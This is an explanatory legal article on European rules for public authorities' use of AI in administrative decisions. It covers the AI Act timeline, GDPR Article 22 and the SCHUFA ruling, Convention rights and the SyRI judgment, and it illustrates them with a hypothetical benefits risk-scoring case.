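# Human oversight and the duty to give reasons when European public authorities use AI

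## What is an AI-assisted administrative decision, and which European law governs it?

An administrative decision is a public authority's binding determination of one person's rights or duties. For example, a tax office sets what someone owes, a consulate refuses a visa, or a benefits office stops a payment. In much of Europe, software now plays some part in such decisions. A decision is AI-assisted if an official makes it after seeing an AI system's score, recommendation or draft, and fully automated if it takes effect without meaningful human involvement. The two can look alike from outside, because an official may sign a decision without having contributed meaningfully to it.

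Many steps towards a decision, such as scoring a file, flagging it or passing it to a colleague, are not decisions in this sense because they do not change the person's rights. Administrative law attaches most of its protections (the right to be heard, to see the file, to receive reasons, to go to court) to the final decision. This creates a difficulty with algorithmic systems, because much of what determines the outcome happens earlier, when an authority chooses a system, its data and its cut-off point. The person affected can usually contest those choices only after they have led to a decision in their own case.

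### Three uses of a system

An AI system can decide alone, advise an official, or select people for checks. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a collection of worked examples on the EU's help desk for its AI legislation, includes all three uses.

A system that decides alone might compare the data in an application for social benefits with external databases and decide whether the applicant is eligible. An advisory system might work out whether a jobless person qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and at what rate, and send a recommendation to a case handler. A selection system might search applications for sickness benefit for irregularities or signs of fraud and flag some applications for a case handler to investigate.

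The European Commission classes the sickness-benefit example as high-risk, although selection seems the mildest of these uses because the system proposes no outcome. Its reason is that a flag exposes the applicant to further scrutiny, delay, suspension or possible refusal. That seems right, and caution is also warranted because one use can turn into another. A flag that should only start an inquiry becomes advice once an official treats it as evidence, and it becomes the decision if payments stop automatically for everyone on the list.

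### Fixed rules and learned models

Authorities use two kinds of software for this work. In fixed-rule software, people write the rule and the software applies it. For example, a rule might reduce a benefit by half of any monthly income above a set amount. Anyone who has the rule and the facts can redo the calculation by hand. The typical mistakes are mistranslating the statute into code and using wrong data, and either one affects every file that relies on the faulty code or data.

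To build a learned model, by contrast, a developer collects past files whose outcomes are known, for example whether the recipient had received too much money. A training procedure then adjusts numerical weights until the model's outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The weight given to a change of address comes from a correlation in the old files, not from anyone's decision, and those files may themselves reflect whom officials chose to investigate. The model's output is an estimate based on how similar people's cases turned out, rather than a finding about the person being assessed.

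The distinction has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (quoted in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). Recital 12 excludes software that merely executes rules written by people. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds an annex for classifying the bodies that certify AI systems, and this annex has a code for "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems" next to its codes for machine learning. A program that reasons from encoded expert knowledge can therefore count as AI, while a plain benefit calculator probably does not. Data protection law and ordinary administrative law apply to both.

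### The case of Ms A

In a hypothetical case, a benefits office in an EU Member State pays income support to 10,000 people. It uses a model trained on earlier files to give each recipient a risk score, which is meant to express how likely it is that the office has overpaid them. The 500 people who score 70 or more go on a list for checking. Of these, 100 had received too much and 400 had received what the law allowed.

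Ms A is on the list with a score of 75, made up as follows.

| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline, the same for everyone | 20 |
| Late declaration of income | 22 |
| Two changes of address | 18 |
| Single-parent household | 15 |
| **Total** | **75** |

An official sees the score and suspends her benefit. The suspension is the administrative decision because it changes her position. This example leaves open whether the official opened the file, telephoned her or did nothing else before suspending the benefit, because much of the law depends on that.

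Of this model's 500 flags, 400 are wrong. If we know only that Ms A is on the list, the best estimate of the chance that she was overpaid is 20 per cent. There is no basis for reading a score of 75 as a 75 per cent chance of overpayment.

The model can still be useful. The case doesn't say how many overpaid people the model missed, but suppose there were another 100 among the 9,500 it did not flag. Then 200 of the 10,000 recipients, or 2 per cent, had received too much. Picking 500 people at random would have found about 10 of them, whereas the model found 100. The model would also have flagged only 400 of the 9,800 people with correct payments, roughly 4 per cent. A supplier could truthfully advertise both figures, even though 80 per cent of the flags were wrong. People with correct payments outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so the 4 per cent wrongly flagged are still four times as many as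 the 100 correctly flagged. A list like this may be a sensible way to decide whose file to open, but it is a very weak ground for stopping someone's income.

The factors behind the score also matter. Ms A would score 53 without the late declaration, 57 without the changes of address, and 60 without the single-parent household. Removing any one of these would have kept her off the list, so she would not be on it if she were raising her child with a partner. Declaring late may breach a duty, but moving house and being a single parent do not, and none of the three shows that the office overpaid her. Such cases are plausible. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) recall in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* that risk scoring falsely marked thousands of families as fraudsters in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

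### Two legal orders

Ms A is subject to two European legal orders as well as her national one. One is that of the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies its European Convention on Human Rights, and Ms A could complain there against her state once she had used the remedies available at home. The Council of Europe has also produced a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention of 2024.

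The European Union is a separate, smaller organisation, and all 27 of its Member States also belong to the Council of Europe. Its fundamental rights are set out in the Charter, and its highest court is the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Ms A could not normally take her case to that court herself. She would sue in a national court, which may, and sometimes must, ask the Court of Justice what EU law means. The answer binds the national court.

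The Convention, the Charter and the EU treaties are binding, as are EU regulations, which apply directly, and directives, which national parliaments have to turn into national law. Other texts from these bodies, such as the Council of Europe's handbook for officials, *The Administration and You*, only offer guidance. According to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, its committee on legal co-operation adopted the handbook's third edition in December 2023 to take account of automated decision-making. The Commission's examples quoted above are also guidance. They match the kind of examples in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which the Commission describes as its own interpretation, not exhaustive and open to later change. A court may find such texts persuasive, but an authority does not break the law merely by departing from them.

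### How far the Charter reaches

Under Article 41 of the Charter, everyone's right to good administration includes impartial and fair treatment within a reasonable time, a hearing before an adverse measure, access to their file, and reasons for decisions. However, Article 41 is addressed only to the institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *YS and Others* (2014). Ms A could rely on it directly if an EU agency had suspended a payment to her, but she cannot rely on it against a national benefits office.

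A national authority that applies EU law still owes much the same duties as an EU agency, though they come from a different legal source. Good administration is one of the EU's unwritten general principles, which the Court of Justice developed in its case law long before the Charter existed. In *H.N.*, decided in the same year as *YS*, the Court held that Article 41 reflects this principle, whose requirements Member States must respect when they implement EU law.

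The words "when they implement EU law" limit which national decisions are covered. Article 51 applies the same limit to the whole Charter, which binds Member States only when they are implementing Union law and gives the Union no new powers. The Court of Justice reads "implementing" broadly, to include any situation that EU law governs (*Åkerberg Fransson*, 2013). The limit still excludes decisions that a national authority takes under purely national rules, such as a decision about a benefit that a national parliament designed and funded with no EU legislation behind it.

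Ms A's income support may be such a benefit. If she were a worker from another Member State, claiming under the EU's rules on coordinating social security, the Charter would clearly apply. Without that link, the Charter's rights to private life, data protection and an effective remedy still apply to the scoring, because EU law governs the office's processing of her personal data. It is less clear whether the general principle of good administration also applies to the suspension. One can argue that it does, because the score and the suspension are a single process. But EU data protection law does not regulate when a state may stop paying income support, and Article 51 is meant to keep the Charter out of fields that EU legislation does not regulate. Neither the Convention nor national administrative law has a comparable limit, so a national court would probably begin with those.

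### Three pieces of EU legislation

The GDPR, Regulation 2016/679, governs the handling of personal data in the public and private sectors, whether the tool is a spreadsheet or a neural network. Ms A's score is personal data about her, and producing it is what the GDPR calls profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The office therefore needs a legal basis for the scoring, must keep the data accurate and must tell her certain things about the processing. Article 22 also restricts fully automated decisions. However, the GDPR contains no general rule on how an authority must justify suspending a benefit.

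The Law Enforcement Directive (Directive 2016/680) applies instead of the GDPR when competent authorities, such as police forces and prosecutors, process data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences or to carry out criminal penalties. A benefits office that checks for overpayment stays under the GDPR. If it handed Ms A's file to the police on suspicion of fraud, their use of the same score would fall under the national law that transposes the Directive, so the details would differ between countries.

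The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates the AI system itself, and much of it resembles product safety law. Kastanas and Pavlidis describe its four levels of risk: unacceptable (and therefore prohibited), high, limited and minimal. Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. Some fall on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, the body that uses it. In Ms A's case, the supplier of the model is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. The GDPR and the Directive remain in force alongside the Act, so a single score can fall under more than one set of rules.

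### Which public-sector uses count as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses that matter most to public authorities. Kastanas and Pavlidis give its areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within each area, the Annex names particular uses. For education, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the Austrian social affairs ministry, lists admission, the grading of learning outcomes, the choice of a suitable level of education and the detection of cheating in exams.

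Point 5(a) is the relevant entry for Ms A. In SpringLex's reprint, it covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance, and to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim such benefits and services". The Commission's example of flagging concerns new applications, whereas Ms A was already receiving her benefit. But since point 5(a) also covers revoking and reclaiming benefits, it is hard to see why a model that looks for overpaid recipients would be excluded.

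A system within a listed area can still fall outside the high-risk class if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome. In the European Commission's examples, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular applicant's entitlement is high-risk, because its answers shape the decision. A chatbot that supplies facts from the file, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the case handler reviews the information. Translation tools and summaries of medical reports are exempt on similar conditions. Software that only works out which official should handle an application falls outside point 5(a) altogether. Ms A's benefits office could not rely on these exemptions, because under Article 6(3) a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

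The list has gaps. Under Recital 59, systems that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings do not fall into the law enforcement category, so a model that selects taxpayers for audit may not be subject to high-risk duties even though it works just like the one that flagged Ms A. Kastanas and Pavlidis note that the Act lets harmless uses out of the high-risk class but does not automatically bring in unlisted tools with severe effects. Extending the list requires a formal act of the Commission, and FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the Commission saw no immediate need for one in its review of 22 May 2026.

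### When the AI Act applies

The rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few weeks before that date, the European Parliament and Council postponed them through an amending regulation, published in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the recitals, the reasons for the delay were late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory authorities.

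| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibitions, including the ban on certain forms of social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own date |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
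| 31 December 2030 | Final date for AI components of the EU's large IT systems, such as its visa and border databases |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the two 2030 dates separately. Only the August date applies to ordinary national or local authorities.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision rests on the output of a listed high-risk system and affects them significantly. In the consolidated text, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, it is in Chapter IX, among the remedies. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 6, the rule that makes a system "high-risk", is in the postponed part. A working paper from the Council of the EU, written while the amendment was still a proposal, concluded that provisions such as Article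 86 may already apply but have no practical effect, because no system yet counts as high-risk. The adopted text gives no reason to think otherwise. People can use the right from 2 December 2027.

Even then it may not reach systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the cut-off only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment kept that deadline from the original Act but moved the cut-off for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so systems that authorities introduce in those sixteen months now benefit from the transition as well. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's text widen the transition further by attaching it to the type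 and model of a system. An office could install a new copy of an old model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, provided that the design had stayed the same. The recitals do not specify whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change of design.

Article 111(2) refers to "this Regulation" as a whole, with an exception only for the prohibitions. Read literally, it therefore also defers the duty to explain under Article 86. The wording favours this reading, although one could object that this duty needs no transition period, because explaining a decision to a person requires no redesign of the system. On the literal reading, if an official suspended Ms A's benefit in 2028, she could demand an explanation under the AI Act from an office whose model first came on the market that January, but not from one that had used an unchanged model since 2026.

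## What does the Council of Europe require?

The European Convention on Human Rights already applies to the suspension of Ms A's benefit, regardless of the AI Act's timetable or any link to EU law. No article of the Convention deals specifically with automation or administrative decisions, so the relevant law comes from four general rights: a fair hearing (Article 6), respect for private life (Article 8), an effective remedy (Article 13) and freedom from discrimination (Article 14).

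As of April 2026, the European Court of Human Rights had yet to address AI directly, according to the Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), although it had ruled on technologies with AI features, such as facial recognition. To work out how these rights apply to algorithms, lawyers therefore have to reason from the Court's judgments on other subjects, and from a Dutch judgment that applied the Convention to a risk-scoring system.

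### Article 6: a fair hearing

Article 6 gives everyone the right to a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when their "civil rights and obligations" are in dispute. This includes disputes over social benefits, and in *Salesi v Italy* (1993) the Court applied Article 6 to a non-contributory disability allowance. The Council of Europe's handbook for officials, *The Administration and You* (2024), lists disputes over taxation, immigration and standing for election among those outside Article 6. Someone who contests a visa refusal or a tax assessment therefore has to rely mainly on other articles, even if the authority used the same kind of model as Ms A's benefits office.

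An authority such as the benefits office may decide first without being an independent tribunal, provided that the person can then go to a court with full jurisdiction, meaning one that can examine the questions of fact and law the dispute depends on. *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006) concerned a woman who had claimed housing benefit late and said she had good cause. A review board that included councillors from the paying authority disbelieved her. A judge could quash the board's decision for legal error but could not reassess her credibility. The Court found a violation because the case depended on a simple question of fact that no independent body had decided.

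The Court doesn't always insist on a full rehearing. In *Ali v United Kingdom* (2015), which concerned housing for a homeless family, it accepted a more limited review in view of the safeguards in the authority's own procedure and the nature of the scheme. Ms A's case looks closer to *Tsfayo*. Whether the office overpaid her depends on what she earned and when, so a court that could only check whether the official had followed the procedure for handling scores would not be enough. (Article 47 of the Charter gives a parallel right to a court in cases under EU law.)

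The court must also give reasons. It need not answer every argument, but it must answer one that could decide the case. In *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), a tenant argued that his landlord had sued too late. The appeal court ordered his eviction without mentioning the point, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. If Ms A produces payslips that match her declarations, they could decide her case, and the court cannot answer them by citing a score of 75. This duty falls on the court, not the office, but a court can hardly give proper reasons for upholding a suspension if the office cannot explain what it was based on.

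Finally, each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case, a principle known as equality of arms. According to the Council of Europe's 2026 handbook, this implies that a party should know what role an AI system played in the proceedings, what criteria it uses and how it may have affected the outcome. The European Court of Human Rights has not yet required this, but in one case it ruled on evidence that a party had no means of testing.

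### Evidence that a party cannot test

The applicant in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) was a teacher. After the attempted coup of 2016, Turkish courts convicted him of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. The decisive evidence was his use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging application. The intelligence service had obtained data from ByLock's server in Lithuania and kept them for months before passing them to prosecutors. The defence saw the authorities' reports on the data but not the data themselves.

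The Court accepted that national security, other people's rights or the volume of material can justify withholding evidence from a defendant. But the proceedings must then make up for the disadvantage, and his did not. The Turkish courts never explained why he could not have the raw data. They did not respond to his request for an independent examination, and the appeal court ruled without waiting for the content of his messages. The Court held that if the defence cannot test evidence at first hand, judges must subject its integrity and reliability to "the most searching scrutiny". It found a breach of Article 6 by 16 votes to 1, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). Courthouse News reported in *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) that the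 Court later found Türkiye had also denied a fair trial to 239 other people convicted on ByLock evidence.

*Yalçınkaya* is useful for risk scores because the weak point in the case against the applicant was the inference from using the ByLock application to belonging to the organisation. The Court had no sufficient reason to doubt that he had used ByLock, since telephone and internet records also indicated that he had. The Turkish courts had adopted the intelligence service's view that only members used it, although anyone could download it from public sites until early 2016, and they did not deal with his objections. Ms A similarly accepts the facts behind her score but disputes the inference from them to an overpayment.

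The analogy is limited because *Yalçınkaya* was a criminal case, and the Court allows states more latitude in civil cases, although equality of arms applies there too. The case against the applicant also rested almost entirely on the ByLock evidence. If the office used the score only to choose Ms A's file and then established an overpayment from payroll records, she could challenge those records but would have a much weaker claim to examine the model. If the official suspended her benefit because of the score alone, much of the reasoning in *Yalçınkaya* would apply.

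*Sigurður Einarsson and Others v Iceland* (2019) is less helpful to her. Prosecutors had used e-discovery software to search a very large collection of documents, and the defendants complained that they had no access to the full collection. According to the Council of Europe's handbook, the Court thought that denying access to at least one set of data raised an issue under Article 6. It nevertheless found no violation, because the prosecutors did not know the contents of the full collection either and the defendants had never formally asked a court to order access. Ms A should therefore formally request access. A benefits office might argue that its supplier keeps the model secret from both sides, so neither has an advantage. I would not expect that argument to succeed where the office relies on the model's output against her.

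### Article 8: private life

Article 8 applies earlier than Article 6, because collecting and scoring personal data can interfere with private life before anyone takes a decision. The state must show that the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate. People must also be able to find the law and foresee how it may affect them, and the law must contain safeguards against arbitrary use.

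The leading judgment is *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008). The police had indefinitely kept the fingerprints, cell samples and DNA profiles of two people who had not been convicted. The Court called for clear, detailed rules on matters such as storage, use, access by third parties and destruction, and found the indiscriminate retention disproportionate. It added that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology bears a "special responsibility" for striking the right balance. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the police had used facial recognition to find a peaceful protester, and the Court again found a violation of Article 8.

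Both cases concerned policing, and states have more freedom in social policy. According to the Council of Europe's handbook, the Court generally respects a state's choices there unless they are "manifestly without reasonable foundation". That freedom clearly covers who should receive a benefit and how much, but it is less clear that it applies equally to the methods an authority uses to search people's data for signs of fraud.

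### The SyRI judgment

In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court had to decide how Article 8 applies to such a search. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a system for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the Dutch state, and a trade union federation joined them.

Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and certain other bodies could form an alliance and ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run SyRI for a particular project. Four of the five projects launched from 2015 targeted named neighbourhoods. The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, education, pensions and health insurance.

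A foundation processed the data for the minister. It combined the files, replaced names and identifying numbers with codes, and ran the result against a risk model. The model gave points for each indicator it found, with more points for less probable indicators. A total above a fixed cut-off produced a potential hit. The foundation then decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who selected the people worth investigating. The minister issued a risk report on each person selected. The report could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could obtain it on request. The law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned.

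The court accepted much of the state's case, agreeing that fraud was a serious problem, that the government should use new technology against it, and that linking data for this purpose served a legitimate aim. It also acknowledged the safeguards in the legislation, such as the closed list of data categories, the coding of names and the limits on retention. It left open whether the law was accessible and foreseeable enough, and whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under the GDPR. But it found that a report significantly affected a person's private life, even though no authority could impose a sanction based on the report alone.

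The state lost on proportionality, largely because it had kept the model secret. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but would not disclose the indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not check the description or see how the inspectorate had validated the model. They accepted that the government was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

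Because of the secrecy, people with a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and people without one could not know whether the authorities had processed their data properly. Outsiders could not check for discriminatory effects, a risk the government had acknowledged. The court concluded that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to strike a fair balance. It declared that section 65 of the act on the organisation of work and income agencies, which was the legal basis for SyRI, had no binding effect, along with chapter 5a of the accompanying decree. The declaration did not cover section 64, which lets authorities share data in alliances.

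Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal. It describes the ruling as an order to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis, but that description goes further than the court's reasoning. The court objected to this particular law with the safeguards it had, and a better law might have survived.

The judgment also has limited authority elsewhere, because it comes from a court of first instance and does not bind other countries. The judges used EU data protection principles to interpret Article 8, assuming that the Convention protects people at least as much in this respect. The European Court of Human Rights might not agree on every point. But the main difficulty would arise even under the Convention alone, because a court cannot find an interference proportionate if the state withholds the information needed to assess it.

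### Article 14: discrimination

Article 14 prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of other Convention rights. This seldom excludes benefit cases, because the protection of property under Protocol No. 1 usually covers entitlement to a benefit. Protocol No. 12 extends the prohibition to any right set out in law, but only 20 states have ratified it. Under Article 14, a state needs an objective and reasonable justification for treating people in similar situations differently because of an identifiable characteristic. It also needs one for a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage.

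In *D.H. and Others v Czech Republic* (2007), authorities had used psychological tests to place Roma children in special schools. The applicants' figures for Ostrava indicated that about half of Roma pupils attended such schools, compared with less than 2 per cent of other pupils. The Court accepted these statistics as sufficient to presume indirect discrimination, without proof of intent. The state then had to justify the difference and failed. The judgment is a good model for challenges to AI scoring because the discrimination resulted from an apparently neutral test.

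The 15 points that Ms A received for being a single parent could lead to such a challenge. Most single parents are women, so the factor probably raises women's scores more often than men's. To prove it, she would need figures on everyone the model flagged, and only the office has those. The Council of Europe's handbook says the Court has shifted the burden of proof to the authorities where the relevant facts are largely known only to them, which is arguably true of AI systems. Differences in treatment based on sex also require "very weighty reasons", and a correlation in old files would be a poor justification.

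Leaving sex or ethnicity out of the data does not remove the problem. The handbook warns that postcodes or spending habits can act as proxies, correlating with a protected characteristic closely enough to reproduce its effect.

### Article 13: an effective remedy

Article 13 entitles anyone with an arguable claim under the Convention to a remedy before a national authority. The authority need not be a court, but it must be able to examine the substance of the claim and provide appropriate relief, in practice as well as in law. In *De Souza Ribeiro v France* (2012), the authorities removed a man from French Guiana less than an hour after he had applied to a court. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 13 taken together with Article 8, because he had no real chance to use the remedy that existed in law.

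Ms A gains little from Article 13, since Article 6 already gives her stronger rights. Article 13 matters more in immigration cases, where Article 6 does not apply. The Court has held that people facing removal must receive enough information to use the available procedures and support their complaints. The Council of Europe's handbook concludes that authorities must be transparent about AI in border control, because otherwise people may not know that a system influenced the decision. Article 13 could also help someone who is the subject of a risk report, like the people in the SyRI register, but has not yet received a decision to appeal against.

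### Handbooks and recommendations

The Council of Europe has supplemented these rights with non-binding guidance. In 2007 its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a recommendation on good administration. The recommendation calls for a hearing before an adverse decision and for reasons that state the legal and factual grounds. The Committee adopted further recommendations on algorithmic systems in 2020 and on profiling in 2021.

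*The Administration and You*, the Council of Europe's handbook, turns the general recommendations into 21 principles for officials. Before the handbook's third edition, Wolswinkel's *Draft comparative study on administrative law and the use of AI* (2022) examined replies from 24 member states and found little administrative legislation specifically on automated decisions. Courts were relying on general principles instead, and the third edition follows the same approach. It starts from the premise that people should treat an algorithmic decision as if a public official had made it, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. It also calls for additional safeguards because of the imbalance of power between authorities and individuals. An authority that follows this guidance cannot use its software as an excuse for failing to hold a hearing or give good reasons.

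The Council of Europe's 2026 handbook is more specific about AI. It recommends that systems that may affect human rights have complete, tamper-proof logs that supervisory bodies can inspect. It advises that a person examine individual results when authorities screen travellers for security risks. It also warns that human involvement may not be enough to prevent discrimination. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand but did not know why the system had given them high scores. The handbook is meant to help governments apply existing standards, and it expressly avoids predicting how the Court will decide future cases.

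### The Framework Convention on AI

The Framework Convention of 2024 would turn some of this guidance into treaty obligations. It covers public authorities and private bodies acting for them, with exceptions that include national security.

Article 8 requires states to have transparency and oversight rules suited to the context and the risk. Article 14, on remedies and records, requires them to ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, and that authorised bodies and, where appropriate, affected people can obtain the documentation. The information must be sufficient to contest a decision that a system made or substantially informed. That wording includes AI-assisted decisions, so an official's signature would not exclude Ms A's suspension.

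Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. These should include human oversight, with a person reviewing the decision before or after it is made, according to the Council of Europe handbook's summary of the treaty's explanatory report. Under the same article, states should also seek to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. This would help someone who asks a benefits chatbot questions, but not Ms A, who never interacted with the model that scored her and would have to rely on the information duties in Article 14.

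These provisions leave states considerable discretion. States must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations already require them, and must give affected people information only "where appropriate and applicable". The treaty does not create a court or a right of individual complaint. Its main contribution is to specify what people need to know to use the remedies they already have.

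The treaty is not yet in force, although some websites report that it took effect in 2025. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect just over three months after that. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie*, showed no other ratification on 1 September 2026. Several countries had signed, most recently Albania in June, but a signature is not a ratification. Ratifications after 1 September could not bring the treaty into force before January 2027.

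Even then, it might change little within the EU at first. The Union intends to implement it through the AI Act and other existing EU law, and the AI Act's rules for systems like the one that scored Ms A do not apply until December 2027.

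## When may an authority let a system decide alone?

The Convention has no rule against automation as such, but EU law does. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, and therefore the scoring of Ms A.

The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). Lawyers generally call it *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. The Court held that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle, which an authority can breach even if nobody invokes it. If software stopped Ms A's payments unaided and no exception applied, the office would be acting unlawfully whether or not she complained.

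### The three conditions

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has the required effect.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, relying on recital 71, which says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The term is therefore broader than "administrative decision" in national law. A step that administrative lawyers regard as preparatory, such as scoring Ms A's file, can be a decision under Article 22.

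The second condition is clearly met if payments stop automatically for everyone who scores 70 or more. If an official must confirm each suspension, the answer depends on whether their involvement is meaningful.

A suspension has a legal effect because it takes away a payment to which Ms A may be entitled. Her place on the list is harder to classify. If it only leads an official to open her file, the effect on her is slight and Article 22 probably doesn't apply. If the office withholds her money while it checks, the effect is significant, even if the office calls the step provisional. The wording of Article 22 also covers favourable decisions, so an authority that grants child benefit automatically needs an exception too.

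### What an authorising law must contain

Article 22(2) allows three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. The first two are of little use to a benefits office. It has no contract with Ms A, and under the GDPR's recitals, consent given to a public authority is suspect, because someone who needs the money can hardly refuse. Authorities therefore depend on the third exception.

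A statute that lets the office suspend benefits by automated decision must itself lay down suitable safeguards. Article 22(3) lists minimum safeguards only for decisions based on a contract or consent, so the Court used recital 71 to determine what authorising laws must contain. They must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision. They must also oblige the authority to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, minimise the risk of errors, correct inaccurate data, keep the data secure and prevent discriminatory effects.

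Recital 71 names monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which the law may authorise automated decisions. A parliament could therefore authorise automated benefit checks by law, but it could not exempt them from the rest of the GDPR. According to the CJEU, the processing must still satisfy the Article 5 principles, including accuracy and data minimisation, and have a legal basis under Article 6. A law that let the office stop payments automatically based on a model whose flags are wrong four times out of five would probably not meet these requirements.

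The law must also cover the right activity. The German court that referred *SCHUFA* had serious doubts about the national provision on credit scoring, partly because it regulated the use of scores but not their production. A benefits statute could have the same weakness if it regulated how officials use a risk score but not who may calculate it or from what data.

The Court left states more room to make their own rules in the public sector. They may adopt specific rules for processing needed to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, but they may not add rules to the grounds on which a private credit agency typically relies, such as consent or its legitimate interests.

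### Sensitive data and children

Article 22(4) is stricter about special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. An authority may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards. That law must be proportionate and respect the essence of the right to data protection.

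An office can hardly decide on a disability benefit without health data, so automating that decision requires this stricter kind of law. Ms A's three factors do not obviously fall into a special category. However, the Court held in *OT* (2022) that data can be sensitive if they indirectly reveal sensitive information. Its example was the name of a person's spouse or partner, which may disclose sexual orientation. Article 22(4) could therefore apply to a model that processes the names of everyone in a household, even if its designers never meant to use sensitive data.

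Recital 71 adds that such a measure "should not concern a child". A recital isn't binding by itself, but a court could use it to interpret an authorising law narrowly, for example if software alone allocated school places.

### The rule for police and prosecutors

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive contains a similar rule for the authorities it covers. National law must prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on the person or significantly affect them, unless an EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 makes no exception for contracts or consent.

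The word "adverse" makes the rule narrower than Article 22, since a police system could decide in someone's favour without special authorisation. The Directive is more explicit about discrimination. Article 11(3) prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of special categories of data, even if a human takes the final decision. If the benefits office passed Ms A's file to the police, the prohibition would still apply even if officers reviewed the score.

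### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a private company that tells banks and other clients how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. Like the model that scored Ms A, its method uses the records of similar people to predict what someone will do.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased. The company gave her the score and broadly outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

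The Court said yes, provided that the client "draws strongly" on the score. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The score therefore significantly affected the person before the bank formally refused the loan.

The Court's main argument was that a narrower reading of "decision" would make it possible to circumvent Article 22. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision and the score was mere preparation, SCHUFA would escape Article 22, even though its calculation had largely settled the outcome. OQ would also be unable to obtain the additional information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. SCHUFA would not owe it to her because it had taken no decision, and the bank could not supply it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

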